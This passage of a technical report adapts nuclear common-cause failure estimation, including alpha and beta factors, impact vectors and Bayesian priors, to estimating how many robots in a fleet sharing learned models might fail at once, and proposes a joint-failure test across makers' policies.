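The formula makes the largest events almost impossible. With r = 0.3, more than half the fleet would misbehave in the same hour about once in 20 million years. That figure isn't credible, because a single bad update or date fault could cause such an event. The two-parameter version also underestimated the probability of the largest failures for valves and control rods.

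Suppose that, in addition to the varying stress, a shock makes every robot misbehave once in 50 years on average. To keep each robot's total failure rate at 1 in 10,000 per hour, the analyst lowers the rate of other failures by 2.3%. At all three correlations, the level exceeded in one hour a year then changes by at most four robots and the ten-year level rises by less than 7%, but the hundred-year level becomes 10,000 robots.

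An operator planning for an ordinary bad year could therefore leave the shock out of the model but would need a good estimate of r, while one planning for the worst hour in a century needs the frequency of the shock and hardly needs r. Ordinary operating records can help estimate r, but a few years of them will probably contain no such shock.

Mankamo's extreme load lies between these two cases because its severity varies. For reactor components, he suggests starting with p_xtr at 3% of p_tot and correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. With those values, more than about 370 robots in the example fleet would misbehave at once in one hour a year. An extreme load would occur about once in 12 years. It would affect fewer than 100 robots in a quarter of cases, more than 1,600 in half, and more than 5,000 in three out of ten. More than half the fleet would misbehave at once about every 40 years, compared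 with less than once in 50,000 years under the base load alone.

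## Estimate the parameters from records of past events

The models so far need alpha factors, affected fractions or correlations, and the example fleet's values are invented. Reactor analysts estimate these parameters from reports of real failures, using a procedure that the NRC published in 1988 and still follows in outline. They find the events, code each one as an impact vector, convert the vectors to the group size of interest and add them up. Then they combine the totals with a prior distribution, which represents what they believed before they saw the data.

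### Finding the events

US plants report equipment failures to an industry database and file separate reports with the NRC. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which maintains the NRC's database of common-cause failures, search both sources for cases where a shared cause may have affected several components. According to *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021), two analysts review each event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience from plant assessments, and outside experts do a final review. Even so, analysts can interpret the same report differently.

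To estimate how likely a failure is to spread, analysts also have to count the failures that had no shared cause, because an alpha factor is a share of all failure events. For 1997 to 2015, the database gave Ma and colleagues 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 separate failures.

### Coding one ambiguous event

An impact vector is a coded record of one past event, giving the probability that it failed 0, 1, 2 or more components. Suppose that a plant tests its three pumps and finds that two have clearly failed and the third is worn. The analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the third pump would also have failed in a real emergency. If it would have worked, the event is (0, 1, 0): no events of size one, one of size two and none of size three. If it would have failed, the event is (0, 0, 1). The impact vector is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

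0.9 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.9, 0.1)

Ma and colleagues use this example. The analyst must also judge whether the pumps failed from one cause, and whether they failed close enough together in time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), the coding manual for the database, has a factor for each judgment. Suppose the two factors together give a 50% chance that the failures count as one common-cause event. The entries for two and three pumps then fall by half, to 0.45 and 0.05. The other 50% is the chance that the pumps failed separately, which adds 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0.1) = 1.05 to the entry for single failures. The final vector is (1.05, 0.45, 0.05). The total is still 1.05 + 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.05 = 2.1 failed pumps, the same number the analyst began with.

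One real entry, from 1998, lists 1.8 single failures and 0.1 double failures for a pair of components. These counts are consistent with both components failing outright, with a 10% chance that the failures had a shared cause.

A fleet's impact vector could have 10,000 entries, but nearly all would be zero. Suppose 300 robots misbehave within an hour, and engineers estimate a 70% chance that they share one cause and a 30% chance that there were two unrelated causes, one affecting 200 robots and the other 100. The vector then has 0.7 at size 300, 0.3 at size 200 and 0.3 at size 100. The operator only needs to store those three entries.

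### Converting between group sizes

Plants have different numbers of pumps, so an analyst who wants alpha factors for pairs has to use events from groups of three, four or more. Converting to a smaller group is simple. The analyst imagines the three-pump plant with one pump missing, chosen at random. A failure of two pumps then leaves both members of the remaining pair failed one time in three and one of them failed two times in three. For the example, this gives

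- (2/3) × 1.05 + (2/3) × 0.45 = 1.0 single failures, and
- (1/3) × 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.2 double failures.

Converting to a larger group means guessing what would have happened to components that did not exist. Analysts do this with the binomial failure rate model, writing its failure probability p as ρ (rho). If a shared cause fails both pumps of a pair, it would have failed all of a group of three with probability ρ and all of a group of four with probability ρ². The chance for four is 0.64 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.04 if ρ is 0.2. Analysts skip this calculation for lethal shocks. The NRC's analysts capped ρ at 0.85 until 2003, when they judged the cap very conservative and lowered it to 0.50.

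Ma and colleagues found an apparent error in the published formulas for inferring the number of double failures in a group of four from those in a pair. With ρ = 0.5, one double failure in a pair should count as 0.30 double failures in the group of four, not 0.25.

That error is small, but for a fleet the estimate would depend heavily on the choice of ρ. If an analyst converted a failure of two robots to a group of 10,000 in this way, the event would involve about 5,000 robots with ρ = 0.5, about 2,000 with ρ = 0.2, and all 10,000 if it were treated as a lethal shock. The analyst can't estimate ρ from records of pairs because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a shared event in a pair always involves two failures, whatever ρ is.

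The analysts distrust the conversion for complete failures. Of the 268 events, 56 were complete, and 34 of those were in pairs. Converting all of them to groups of three, with ρ at 0.5, would add 27 complete failures to the 12 that plants had. INL therefore fits a curve for the share of common-cause events that are complete at each group size. A curve from 2010 falls from 23% for pairs to 0.03% for groups of 16 and would be practically zero for 10,000. Ma and colleagues fitted a different formula to later data. Their curve starts at 51% for pairs and levels off at about 7%, however large the group. Both curves describe reactor groups of 2 to 16. For the fleet with four event sizes, which has about 29 shared events a year, the 2010 curve predicts no fleet-wide events and the later one predicts two a year.

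The NRC's own estimates show how much the method matters for larger groups.

| Alpha factor for losing the whole group | Data from 1980–1995 | Data from 1985–2003 | Data from 1997–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 2 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Groups of 4 | 0.019 | 0.0037 | 0.0025 |
| Groups of 8 | 0.0091 | 0.00014 | 0.00024 |

*Average values for all component types, from Ma and colleagues.*

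From the first column to the second, the estimate for pairs fell by a third and the estimate for groups of eight fell 66-fold. The lower cap on ρ probably accounts for much of this, since each extra component multiplies the estimate by ρ again.

Operators can avoid the worst of the problem by recording events in large groups from the start. The fraction of robots affected in a pilot fleet of 500 applies to 10,000 similar robots, as the parameters of Mankamo's model do, but this works less well for small events. A cause that reaches five robots in 10,000 would reach none of the 500 in a pilot about 77% of the time and one about 20% of the time, so it would rarely look like a shared failure.

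### Updating a prior

Once the impact vectors all describe the same group size, the analyst adds them. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues have 442.91 separate failures, 12.26 single failures from the impact vectors and 7.25 double failures. Double failures are 7.25 / 462.42 of the total, or 0.0157.

Analysts could stop there, but many components have so few failures that the share would be zero or absurdly high. So they begin with a prior, built from events at all plants and for all types of component. For an alpha factor the prior is a beta distribution, with two parameters that work like counts of imaginary events. The one in this example has 0.435 double failures and 10.246 other events, an average of 0.041. To update it, the analyst adds the real counts to the imaginary ones:

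(0.435 + 7.252) / (10.681 + 462.424) = 0.0162

The prior counts as fewer than 11 imaginary events, so it hardly matters against 462 real ones. It matters a great deal for a component with five recorded failures, all separate. The data alone give an alpha factor of 0, while the update gives 0.435 / 15.681 = 0.028, which is above 0 only because of the prior.

Ma and colleagues also found that the NRC's reports from 2007 to 2015 listed a prior with an average of 0.026 for pairs, while its software kept using the 2005 prior, with an average of 0.041. The mismatch was harmless for well-documented pumps, but the estimate for the component with five failures would have been noticeably lower under the newer prior.

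### What decades of reactor records give

The NRC is recording fewer common-cause events. Ma and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, report 164 in 1997–2001, 106 in 2002–2006, 78 in 2007–2011, 44 in 2012–2016, and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The yearly average fell from 32.8 to 3.3, and complete failures fell from 25 in the first period to 2 in the last. The decline is good for the plants, but as the counts shrink, the estimates depend more on the prior. Analysts expect estimation to become steadily harder and may need a new method.

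The count also depends partly on what an analyst treats as a failure. Wishart and colleagues note that 53 of 164 events from 2006 to 2020 involved instruments that had drifted outside their permitted settings, which arguably is not a failure.

Alpha factors differ severalfold between types of component. Compared with the generic prior, the average factors are 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators, 20% to 100% higher for valves, and two to three times as high for strainers, which filter debris from cooling water. A strainer's prior is therefore at least three times a pump's and may be ten times as high. INL plans to use a separate prior for each type in its next update, which covers data through 2025.

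*Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes a similar procedure for Nordic plants, using Swedish, Finnish and German records. Its rates for groups of four emergency diesel generators, summed over all possible combinations, imply that exactly two fail to start about 0.76 times per million hours, exactly three 0.12 times and all four 0.13 times. A cause that disables more than two generators is therefore about as likely to disable all four as exactly three. But the uncertainty is enormous, with the 95th percentile for losing all four about 46,000 times the 5th.

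### Separate numbers for separate causes

The NRC sometimes has to judge how serious an incident was, for example a pump failure after poor maintenance. Plant owners objected that ordinary alpha factors include failures from all causes, including those unrelated to the incident. In response, the NRC and INL developed causal alpha factors, which separate events by cause, as O'Connor and Mosleh do. INL sorts causes into component, design, environment, human and other.

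| Cause group | Average alpha factor compared with the generic prior |
|---|---|
| Component, such as wear | About 50% lower |
| Design, manufacture and installation | About 40–80% higher |
| Environment, such as heat or debris | About 2–3 times as high |
| Human, such as maintenance errors | Up to 25% lower |
| Other or unknown | About 80% lower |

*Prior averages, from Ma and colleagues (2026).*

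The pattern makes sense because pumps wear out at different rates, while heat or debris affects them all at once. The effect is strongest for what the database calls extreme environmental stress, such as a sudden load of debris in the cooling water intake. Wishart and colleagues report an alpha factor of 0.219 for pairs under this cause, about ten times the generic value.

They think analysts should exclude these events from the statistics. A surge of debris is an event with its own frequency rather than a random equipment failure, and it often shuts down the plant as well. Analysts should estimate how often it happens and then how many components it disables, as they do for fires and floods.

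Wishart and colleagues have other objections to the causal numbers. The database allows only one cause per event, although most failures have several. In an example from the coding manual, maintenance staff leave a control cabinet badly sealed, a steam pipe leaks, and the humidity makes a pump fail. The analyst would probably record the humidity, although the poor seal was the latent fault and the leak was the trigger. The codes are also inconsistent. One joint failure is coded as a manufacturing error, but one of its three component failures is coded as wear. Dividing scarce data by cause leaves some estimates almost meaningless. About a quarter have an error factor (a measure of how far the upper limit lies from the middle estimate) above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop the estimates with error factors above 20 and ask experts instead. Ma and colleagues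 also prefer the estimates by component type for now.

All this is reason not to copy a fleet's alpha factor from a reactor table. Pumps and strainers come from the same plants, under the same rules and the same coding manual, yet their values differ by up to ten times, and there is no reason to treat a learned model as more like a pump than a strainer. If anything, the figures by cause suggest the high end, though this is only a guess about direction. A flaw in a shared model is a design fault, and a trigger that reaches many robots at once resembles an environmental stress.

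### What a fleet's log would need

An operator could collect better data from the first day. For each event, the log should give the number of robots that misbehaved, when each one started misbehaving and when it recovered, the failure mode, and the latent fault and trigger as separate entries. It should also give the number of working robots that carried the faulty version of the part at the time. Håkansson and Johanson list incomplete event reports and wrong observation times among the main difficulties with reactor data. For a fleet, the observation time is the number of robot-hours on each software version.

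The log needs to include routine single failures, and engineers need to investigate enough of them to know whether they share a cause. Among failures with an unknown cause, the reactor database has two common-cause events and about 438 separate failures. Wishart and colleagues suspect that this imbalance comes from how the failures were coded, since analysts may spend more time on the cause of a joint failure. Robot operators would probably do the same, and a shared fault could go unnoticed among a hundred unexplained single failures.

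### Coding real fleet events

Driverless taxis are the closest example of a large robot fleet with a public record. In February 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software on 444 cars because two cars had hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart in Phoenix the previous December. The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move.

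In a one-hour window this is an event of size two in a group of 444, an affected fraction of 0.45%. The recall figure counts the cars that carried the fault, and an analyst who entered it as the number of failures would overstate the event 222-fold. One who entered two unrelated crashes would miss the shared cause entirely. The number of robots that misbehave is the product of three quantities:

carriers × share that meet the trigger × chance that a carrier misbehaves when it does

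If only those two cars passed the truck, the last factor was 1, and the event was small only because the trigger was one truck on one street. A trigger that reaches every car, such as a date, could affect up to all 444.

Recalls therefore help estimate how many robots could carry a fault, but give little idea of the affected fraction.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests caused delays. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cause was therefore partly environmental and partly a shared resource, the remote team, which could not keep up when many cars needed it at once. By the reasoning of Wishart and colleagues, an analyst should estimate how often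 large power cuts happen and how many cars each would stop, instead of adding this event to a table of alpha factors. The number of cars that stopped would depend on the size of the remote team, so a value of ρ from this event would not apply to a fleet with more staff.

According to news reports, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. To code that event, an analyst would need to know how many cars were working in the city at the time. If it was 500, the affected fraction was at least 20%, and if it was 1,000, at least 10%. The analyst would also need to know the cause. If the cars stopped because they lost a central service, the outage is a single event in the fault tree, not a common-cause failure. If each car ran its own copy of a faulty program, the group includes every car with that version, in Wuhan or elsewhere, and the affected fraction could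 be much lower.

We cannot estimate alpha factors from publicly reported incidents, even with all the details, because those incidents became public by being large or dangerous. One robotaxi that stops for five minutes seldom makes the news, so nobody outside the company can count the events that involve only one robot.

### How little a quiet year proves

The fleet with four event sizes has about 2,940 failure events a year, and one in 10,000 involves every robot. If the true share of fleet-wide events is α, the chance of a year without one is (1 − α)^2,940, which equals 5% when α is 0.00102. After a year without a fleet-wide event, the operator can therefore rule out only shares above about 0.001 at 95% confidence. That limit is ten times the assumed share and would mean about three fleet-wide events a year.

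| Quiet period | Highest rate of fleet-wide events not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 3 years | 1 a year |
| 10 years | 1 in 3.3 years |
| 300 years | 1 in 100 years |

*Illustration: the bound is three divided by the number of quiet years.*

Ruling out shares above the assumed 0.0001 would take about ten years without trouble. The robots and software would have to stay much the same throughout, because a year without trouble on one version is little evidence about faults introduced in the next.

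Pooling records from several fleets gives less evidence about faults the fleets share than about faults confined to one fleet. If ten operators each go through the same year without a common-cause failure, they have ten years of evidence about faults confined to one operator's robots. They have only one year of evidence about a fault in a shared model that is triggered by, say, a date, because the trigger would have affected all ten fleets at once.

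Smaller events are easier to estimate. The same fleet averages about 26 events of ten robots a year, so one year's count would usually be within about 20% of the true average. It averages 2.6 events of 1,000 robots a year, so about 7% of years would have none.

Adding a prior does not make the estimate for the largest events reliable, because the result depends on which prior the operator chooses. Suppose the operator starts with the reactor prior for pairs, which has 0.435 imaginary joint failures, and updates it with a year of 2,940 events, none of them fleet-wide. The estimated share of fleet-wide events is then 0.00015, or one every 2.3 years. If the operator starts instead with the 2010 prior for losing all 16 members of a group of 16, which has 0.00464 imaginary failures among about 2,456 events, the same data give one fleet-wide event in about 400 years. Both priors come from reactor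 records, and the operator cannot tell from the fleet's own data which is closer to the fleet's true rate.

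## Test whether shared learned models fail together

Even when logs and reactor priors leave a fleet's largest events uncertain, an assessor can learn something about a shared model without waiting for an accident. This is possible because a program that mishandles an input will usually mishandle it again, whereas a pump that fails to start one day may start the next.

This changes the meaning of the numbers in the hardware models. A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions, here the learned model plus the maker's own software. A policy handles some scenes and mishandles others, and it does not wear out. The scenes a robot meets vary by chance, so the example fleet's rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour is how often a robot meets a scene that its policy mishandles. The rate can rise when a warehouse starts stocking a new product, even though the robot has not changed.

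Beta factors, alpha factors and correlations still work for counting failures from any cause, but each estimate applies only to one software version and one kind of work.

### Copies of one model

Two copies with the same weights give the same output for the same input, with two exceptions. Many policies sample randomly, so copies may choose different actions in the same scene. Processors can also add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which occasionally changes the choice between two nearly equal options. These small differences can grow in a robot because each action changes the next camera image. If sampling leads to a wrong action in 60% of attempts at some scene, about 60% of the copies that encounter it will misbehave.

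Copies that meet unrelated scenes do not fail together any more than chance would have it. Suppose that in a share s of hours, two robots with the same weights meet the same input, or inputs close enough to set off the same fault. Ignoring sampling, the probability that both misbehave in an hour is

P(both) = s × Q + (1 − s) × Q²

With Q = 0.0001 and s = 0.001, this is 0.00000011, 11 times the figure for independent robots. With s = 0, even 10,000 identical copies would produce the same hourly counts as the independent fleet. Shared weights therefore cause a mass failure only when a trigger reaches many robots at once.

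### Versions written separately

Makers A and C use different foundation models, so an operator might expect their robots to fail on different scenes. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why this is too optimistic. They imagined drawing versions at random from all the programs that developers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the probability that such a version fails on input x, which measures how difficult x is. The chance that one version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions that receive the same input both fail with probability

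P(both) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance cannot be negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as chance predicts, and more often whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 scene in 100 is hard, that a policy fails on half of the hard scenes, and that it never fails on the rest:

- one policy fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005;
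- two policies both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025.

Two independent policies would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025, a hundred times less often. Policies can fail together more often than independent ones would even if their developers did not copy from each other or make the same mistake. The mathematics is the same as in Mankamo's Common Load Model, with difficulty in place of stress. Identical copies without sampling are the extreme case, where θ is 0 or 1 for every input and two copies fail together as often as one fails.

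Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that the result changes if the versions come from different development processes. The variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the scenes that are hard for a policy trained on human demonstrations are easy for one trained in simulation, the two could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Using different development processes can therefore help a great deal, but only if it changes which inputs are hard.

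In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

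The versions were reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. At most eight versions failed on the same input, which happened twice.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of building critical software in several versions, and his colleagues objected that the experiment's development process was too loose, and that stricter specification and testing would have removed many of the shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the versions failed independently, and had not argued against using several versions. That year, with Susan Brilliant, they also traced the failures to particular faults in the code and concluded that minor changes to the development process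 would probably not have made much difference. The objection still has some force, since student programs of the 1980s are a poor guide to how much the failures of professional products overlap. But the versions failed together because some inputs were harder than others, and that mechanism does not depend on who writes the programs.

### Measurements on learned models

Learned models have more in common than the students' programs did, because their developers often use similar algorithms and overlapping data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict house prices from the same data. Every pair had positively correlated errors, and the correlation exceeded 0.7 for some pairs of similar algorithms. They also tuned eight language models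 on the same financial news sentences and found more widespread error correlation than among their image classifiers.

Li and colleagues' test of shared foundation models is the closest to the case of makers A and B, but it compares average error rates, not whether models fail together. They tuned each foundation model for several tasks. Image classifiers built on one family of models (VGG) made fewer errors than those built on another (ResNet) on every dataset they used. If the same holds for robots, a weak foundation model would raise the failure rates of both A's and B's robots, but those robots would not necessarily fail on the same scene or in the same hour. They also trained on small samples and did not try to make the models accurate, so failures in finished products could overlap more or less than in these tests.

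In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The method inflates this figure because the error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

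Counting joint failures avoids this problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 language models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), although the best model was right 84% of the time. Chen then calculated how often all 67 would fail if joint failures depended only on the overlap between pairs of models. A statistical model with a single average correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%, both less than half the observed rate.

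The estimate is based on those 17 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key, or a grader that misread an unusual answer format, would also make every model look wrong at once. A few such cases among the 17 would noticeably shrink the gap. However, Chen found a similar excess on a harder set of mathematics problems (13 of 298) and on programming problems that the grader checked by running the code (5 of 63, with 18 models).

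The form of the task also affected whether all the models failed together. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually guesses correctly. The results without options are the better comparison for a robot picking up an unfamiliar object, because it has no list of options to choose from.

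### Why pairs are not enough

Groups of policies with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their policies fail together. Suppose an assessor tests three policies on 1,000 scenes, and each policy fails on 100 of them. In both cases below, every pair fails together on 20 scenes.

| Scenes on which | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three policies fail | 20 | 0 |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 60 |
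| Exactly one fails | 240 | 180 |
| None fails | 740 | 760 |

*Illustration: each policy fails on 100 scenes and each pair on 20.*

In the first case, all three policies fail on the same 20 scenes. In the second, each pair of policies fails together on a different set of 20 scenes, and no scene defeats all three. Pairwise statistics would be identical in both cases, but an operator who runs all three policies faces a fleet-wide problem only in the first.

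Estimating group failures from pairwise failures requires assuming a pattern, and the usual one underestimates how often every model fails. It lets that chance shrink toward zero as the group grows, but if some inputs defeat every model, the true chance levels off at the frequency of those inputs. Mankamo added the extreme load to his model to address the same underestimate. In Chen's data, the pairwise prediction was necessarily right for groups of two, then became steadily worse until it was about 2.5 times too low for all 67. With three makers, the error from using pairs might be modest, but counting the triple failures requires no extra tests.

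An analyst can also enter the wrong correlation in the Common Load Model's large-group formula. The formula needs the correlation between hidden stresses, but a table of passes and failures gives the correlation between outcomes, which is smaller. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and predicted 0.16%, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high. The mistake would be worse for rare robot failures. In the example fleet, a hidden correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an outcome correlation of about 0.004. Entering 0.004 in the formula would lower the level exceeded in one hour a year from about 210 robots to 2, and the robots would appear to fail independently.

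### How nuclear analysts choose software parameters

Digital reactor protection systems also run identical software in several redundant channels, and nuclear analysts have had to choose beta factors for it with very little data. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared how organizations in six countries would model one invented protection system. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment.) All six started from the same made-up failure probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000 per demand for an application program.

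Most teams set the software beta at or near 1, so if one copy fails, the others are certain or almost certain to fail too. For the software that votes on whether to shut down the reactor, four teams put the chance of losing every copy at 100 in a million. A Czech team got 50 in a million because it divided the given probability among the modules. A German team got 4.2 in a million, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.04. The results changed even more when the teams assumed that the system's two halves could not fail from a shared cause, which lowered the probability of failing to send the shutdown signal about a thousandfold.

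Porthin and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate software parameters, and that analysts typically use standard values or expert judgment. The teams hesitated to treat identical copies as separate components that could fail at different times, and found full dependence hard to argue against. They thought a beta below 1 might be reasonable where the copies do different jobs or run on slightly different timing.

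In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the Humphreys checklist into a scoring table for software. They replaced physical separation with input similarity, and gave that factor and lack of diversity the most weight. The worst grade on either adds 0.24 to beta. They applied the table to eight processors that compare sensor readings with safety limits. Beta was 0.43 for a software failure of all eight, compared with 0.045 for hardware. For the two processors in one division, which read the same sensors, the software beta was 0.57.

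Inputs belong in the table, but adding up the scores can produce odd results. In the same example, another set of processors runs identical software on identical inputs. Their software should nearly always fail together, yet the method attributes 43% of the software failures to individual processors. A similar problem arises for the 8,000 robots that carry foundation model M. With the worst grade for diversity, middle grades on the other subjects, and a separate camera for each robot, beta is 0.26. If every robot received the same input, beta would rise only to 0.50.

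Assessors can also disagree about the grades. In *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture*, Tyrväinen and Björkman (2024) of VTT, Finland's state research center, applied the table to a follow-up to the six-country exercise, in which the reference value of beta was 1. They called the rules for input similarity "not very clear". The rules seemed to require the second-worst grade for two subsystems with partly different inputs, but they found that questionable and gave the second-best grade, which produced a beta of 0.012. The second-worst grade would have produced a beta of about 0.11.

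| How the analysts chose the software beta | Beta | Whole example fleet misbehaves at once |
|---|---|---|
| Full dependence, as most teams in Porthin and colleagues assumed | 1 | once in 14 months |
| Scoring table, same software and partly different inputs, Shorthill and colleagues | 0.43 | once in 2.7 years |
| Scoring table, same software and same inputs, Tyrväinen and Björkman | 0.34–0.36 | once in 3.3 years |
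| Low value, the German team in Porthin and colleagues | about 0.04 | once in 27 years |
| Scoring table, same software in different roles, Tyrväinen and Björkman | 0.012 | once in 96 years |

*Illustration: the last column applies each beta to 10,000 robots in one group, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of starting to misbehave.*

Nobody measured these betas, so their spread reflects differences in judgment and in the systems. The uncertainty may matter less to a reactor than to a fleet. In *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put the scoring method's results into a model of a plant's trip system. They found that shared software failures added little to the system's failure probability, more than 95% of which came from the control rods jamming mechanically. Operators and separate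 automatic systems can also trip a reactor. In a fleet, each misbehaving robot adds to the number that people must deal with, even if a backup would stop it a minute later.

### A joint-failure test

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often control policies from different robot makers fail on the same scene. The success rate of each policy doesn't determine how often they fail together. If one policy fails on 10% of scenes and another on 15%, both might fail on anywhere from 0% to 10% of scenes.

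An assessor could measure the overlap directly:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the fleet's real work, and check that a competent person or a simpler controller can complete each one.
2. Run every maker's finished policy, including its own software and safety monitor, on every scenario from the same starting point.
3. Grade each run by a rule fixed in advance, with stops, wrong actions and dangerous actions counted separately.
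4. Count the scenarios on which each combination of policies fails.
5. Give each count an exact confidence interval.

Without the check in the first step, an impossible task or a simulator defect would look like a fault shared by every maker. If a policy samples its actions, the assessor should run each scenario several times, because a policy that fails half the time may pass a single attempt.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval works even when the count is very small. If K of n scenarios are joint failures, the lower limit is the true rate at which K or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which K or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

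| Policies that fail on the same scenario | Count | Expected if independent | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 2 | 1.2%–3.1% |
| A and C | 8 | 1.8 | 0.35%–1.6% |
| A, B and C | 6 | 0.09 | 0.22%–1.3% |

*Illustration: invented results for 1,000 scenarios, of which A's policy fails 40, B's 50 and C's 45.*

In this example, B's policy fails on half of the scenarios that A's fails on, with an interval of 34% to 66%. This partial overlap is relevant to the earlier decision to put all 8,000 robots that use model M in one group. C's policy, which is built on a different model, fails on only a fifth of the scenarios that A's fails on. The difference suggests that M contributes to the overlap between A and B, but does not prove it, because A and B might also have trained on similar data. All three makers use the same perception component, P. To find out whether P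 causes the failures in the six scenarios where all three policies fail, the assessor could replace it and run those scenarios again. If all three policies still fail, the scenarios are probably just hard.

Showing that joint failures are rare takes many scenarios. If there are no joint failures in n scenarios, the upper limit on the joint failure rate is about 3.7/n, so Chen's 130 multiple-choice questions without a joint failure rule out only rates above about 2.8%. To show that all three policies fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the assessor would need about 37,000 scenarios without a joint failure. Running that many is practical only in simulation, which may leave out details that confuse a real robot. The scenarios also have to be independent draws, because a thousand slight variations on 50 scenes provide little more evidence than the 50 scenes.

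The test measures how far a failure spreads when every policy is given the same scene. The operator has to estimate from logs and knowledge of the sites how often thousands of robots encounter that scene in the same hour. A random sample of ordinary work will contain few of the triggers that affect a whole fleet, so the assessor should build a second set of scenarios for them, such as a clock set to the end of a year, a lost network connection, a new label on every box or a half-installed update. These scenarios are not a random sample, so their results belong in a separate table without a confidence interval. Deliberate attacks do not belong in either set because they have no natural frequency. The assessor has to run both sets again after each new release.

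## Combine several makers and read off the worst case

A joint-failure test can show how often A's and B's robots go wrong on the same scenes. To estimate how many robots would go wrong together, and how often, the operator needs a model of the whole fleet. One option is a layered model, in which each shared part forms a layer with its own shocks, and a shock reaches only the robots that carry that part.

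This model is adapted from reactor practice. Standard reactor models allow each failure mode in only one common-cause group, but each robot in the example fleet belongs to three. The nearest published formula for robots seems to be in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which covers robots that would service computers in orbit. The formula multiplies the chance that enough robots are working, assuming independent failures, by 1 − q, where q is the chance that one cause disables them all. If the first chance is 99.95% and q is 0.1%, the result is 99.85%, so the time without enough robots triples. As in the beta-factor model, there is a single group, and the shared cause disables either every robot in it or none.

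### One layer for each shared part

In the example fleet, each maker's own software averages 0.2 shocks a year, each foundation model 0.05 and the perception component 0.01. For now, we assume that each shock makes every robot in its layer start misbehaving within the same hour.

| Layer | Robots | Shocks per year | Robot failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own software | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
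| B's own software | 3,000 | 0.2 | 600 |
| C's own software | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Foundation model M | 8,000 | 0.05 | 400 |
| Foundation model N | 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Perception component P | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

*Illustration: invented shock rates for the invented fleet.*

A robot's rate of shared failures is the sum of the rates of the layers it belongs to. For one of B's robots, that is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26 a year, and the total is the same for A's and C's. Each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of starting to misbehave, or an average of 0.876 times a year, which leaves 0.616 for causes that affect only that robot. Shared causes account for 30% of its failures. If the analyst used that 30% as a beta factor for the whole fleet, all 10,000 robots would misbehave together 0.26 times a year. In the layered model they do so 0.01 times a year, because most shared causes affect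 only one maker's robots.

The rates are hard to estimate. If M's supplier released five versions a year, a rate of 0.05 a year would mean that one release in 100 causes a mass failure. By the rule for quiet periods, an operator would need about 60 years without an M shock to support that rate at 95% confidence, and about 300 years without a P shock to support P's rate of 0.01.

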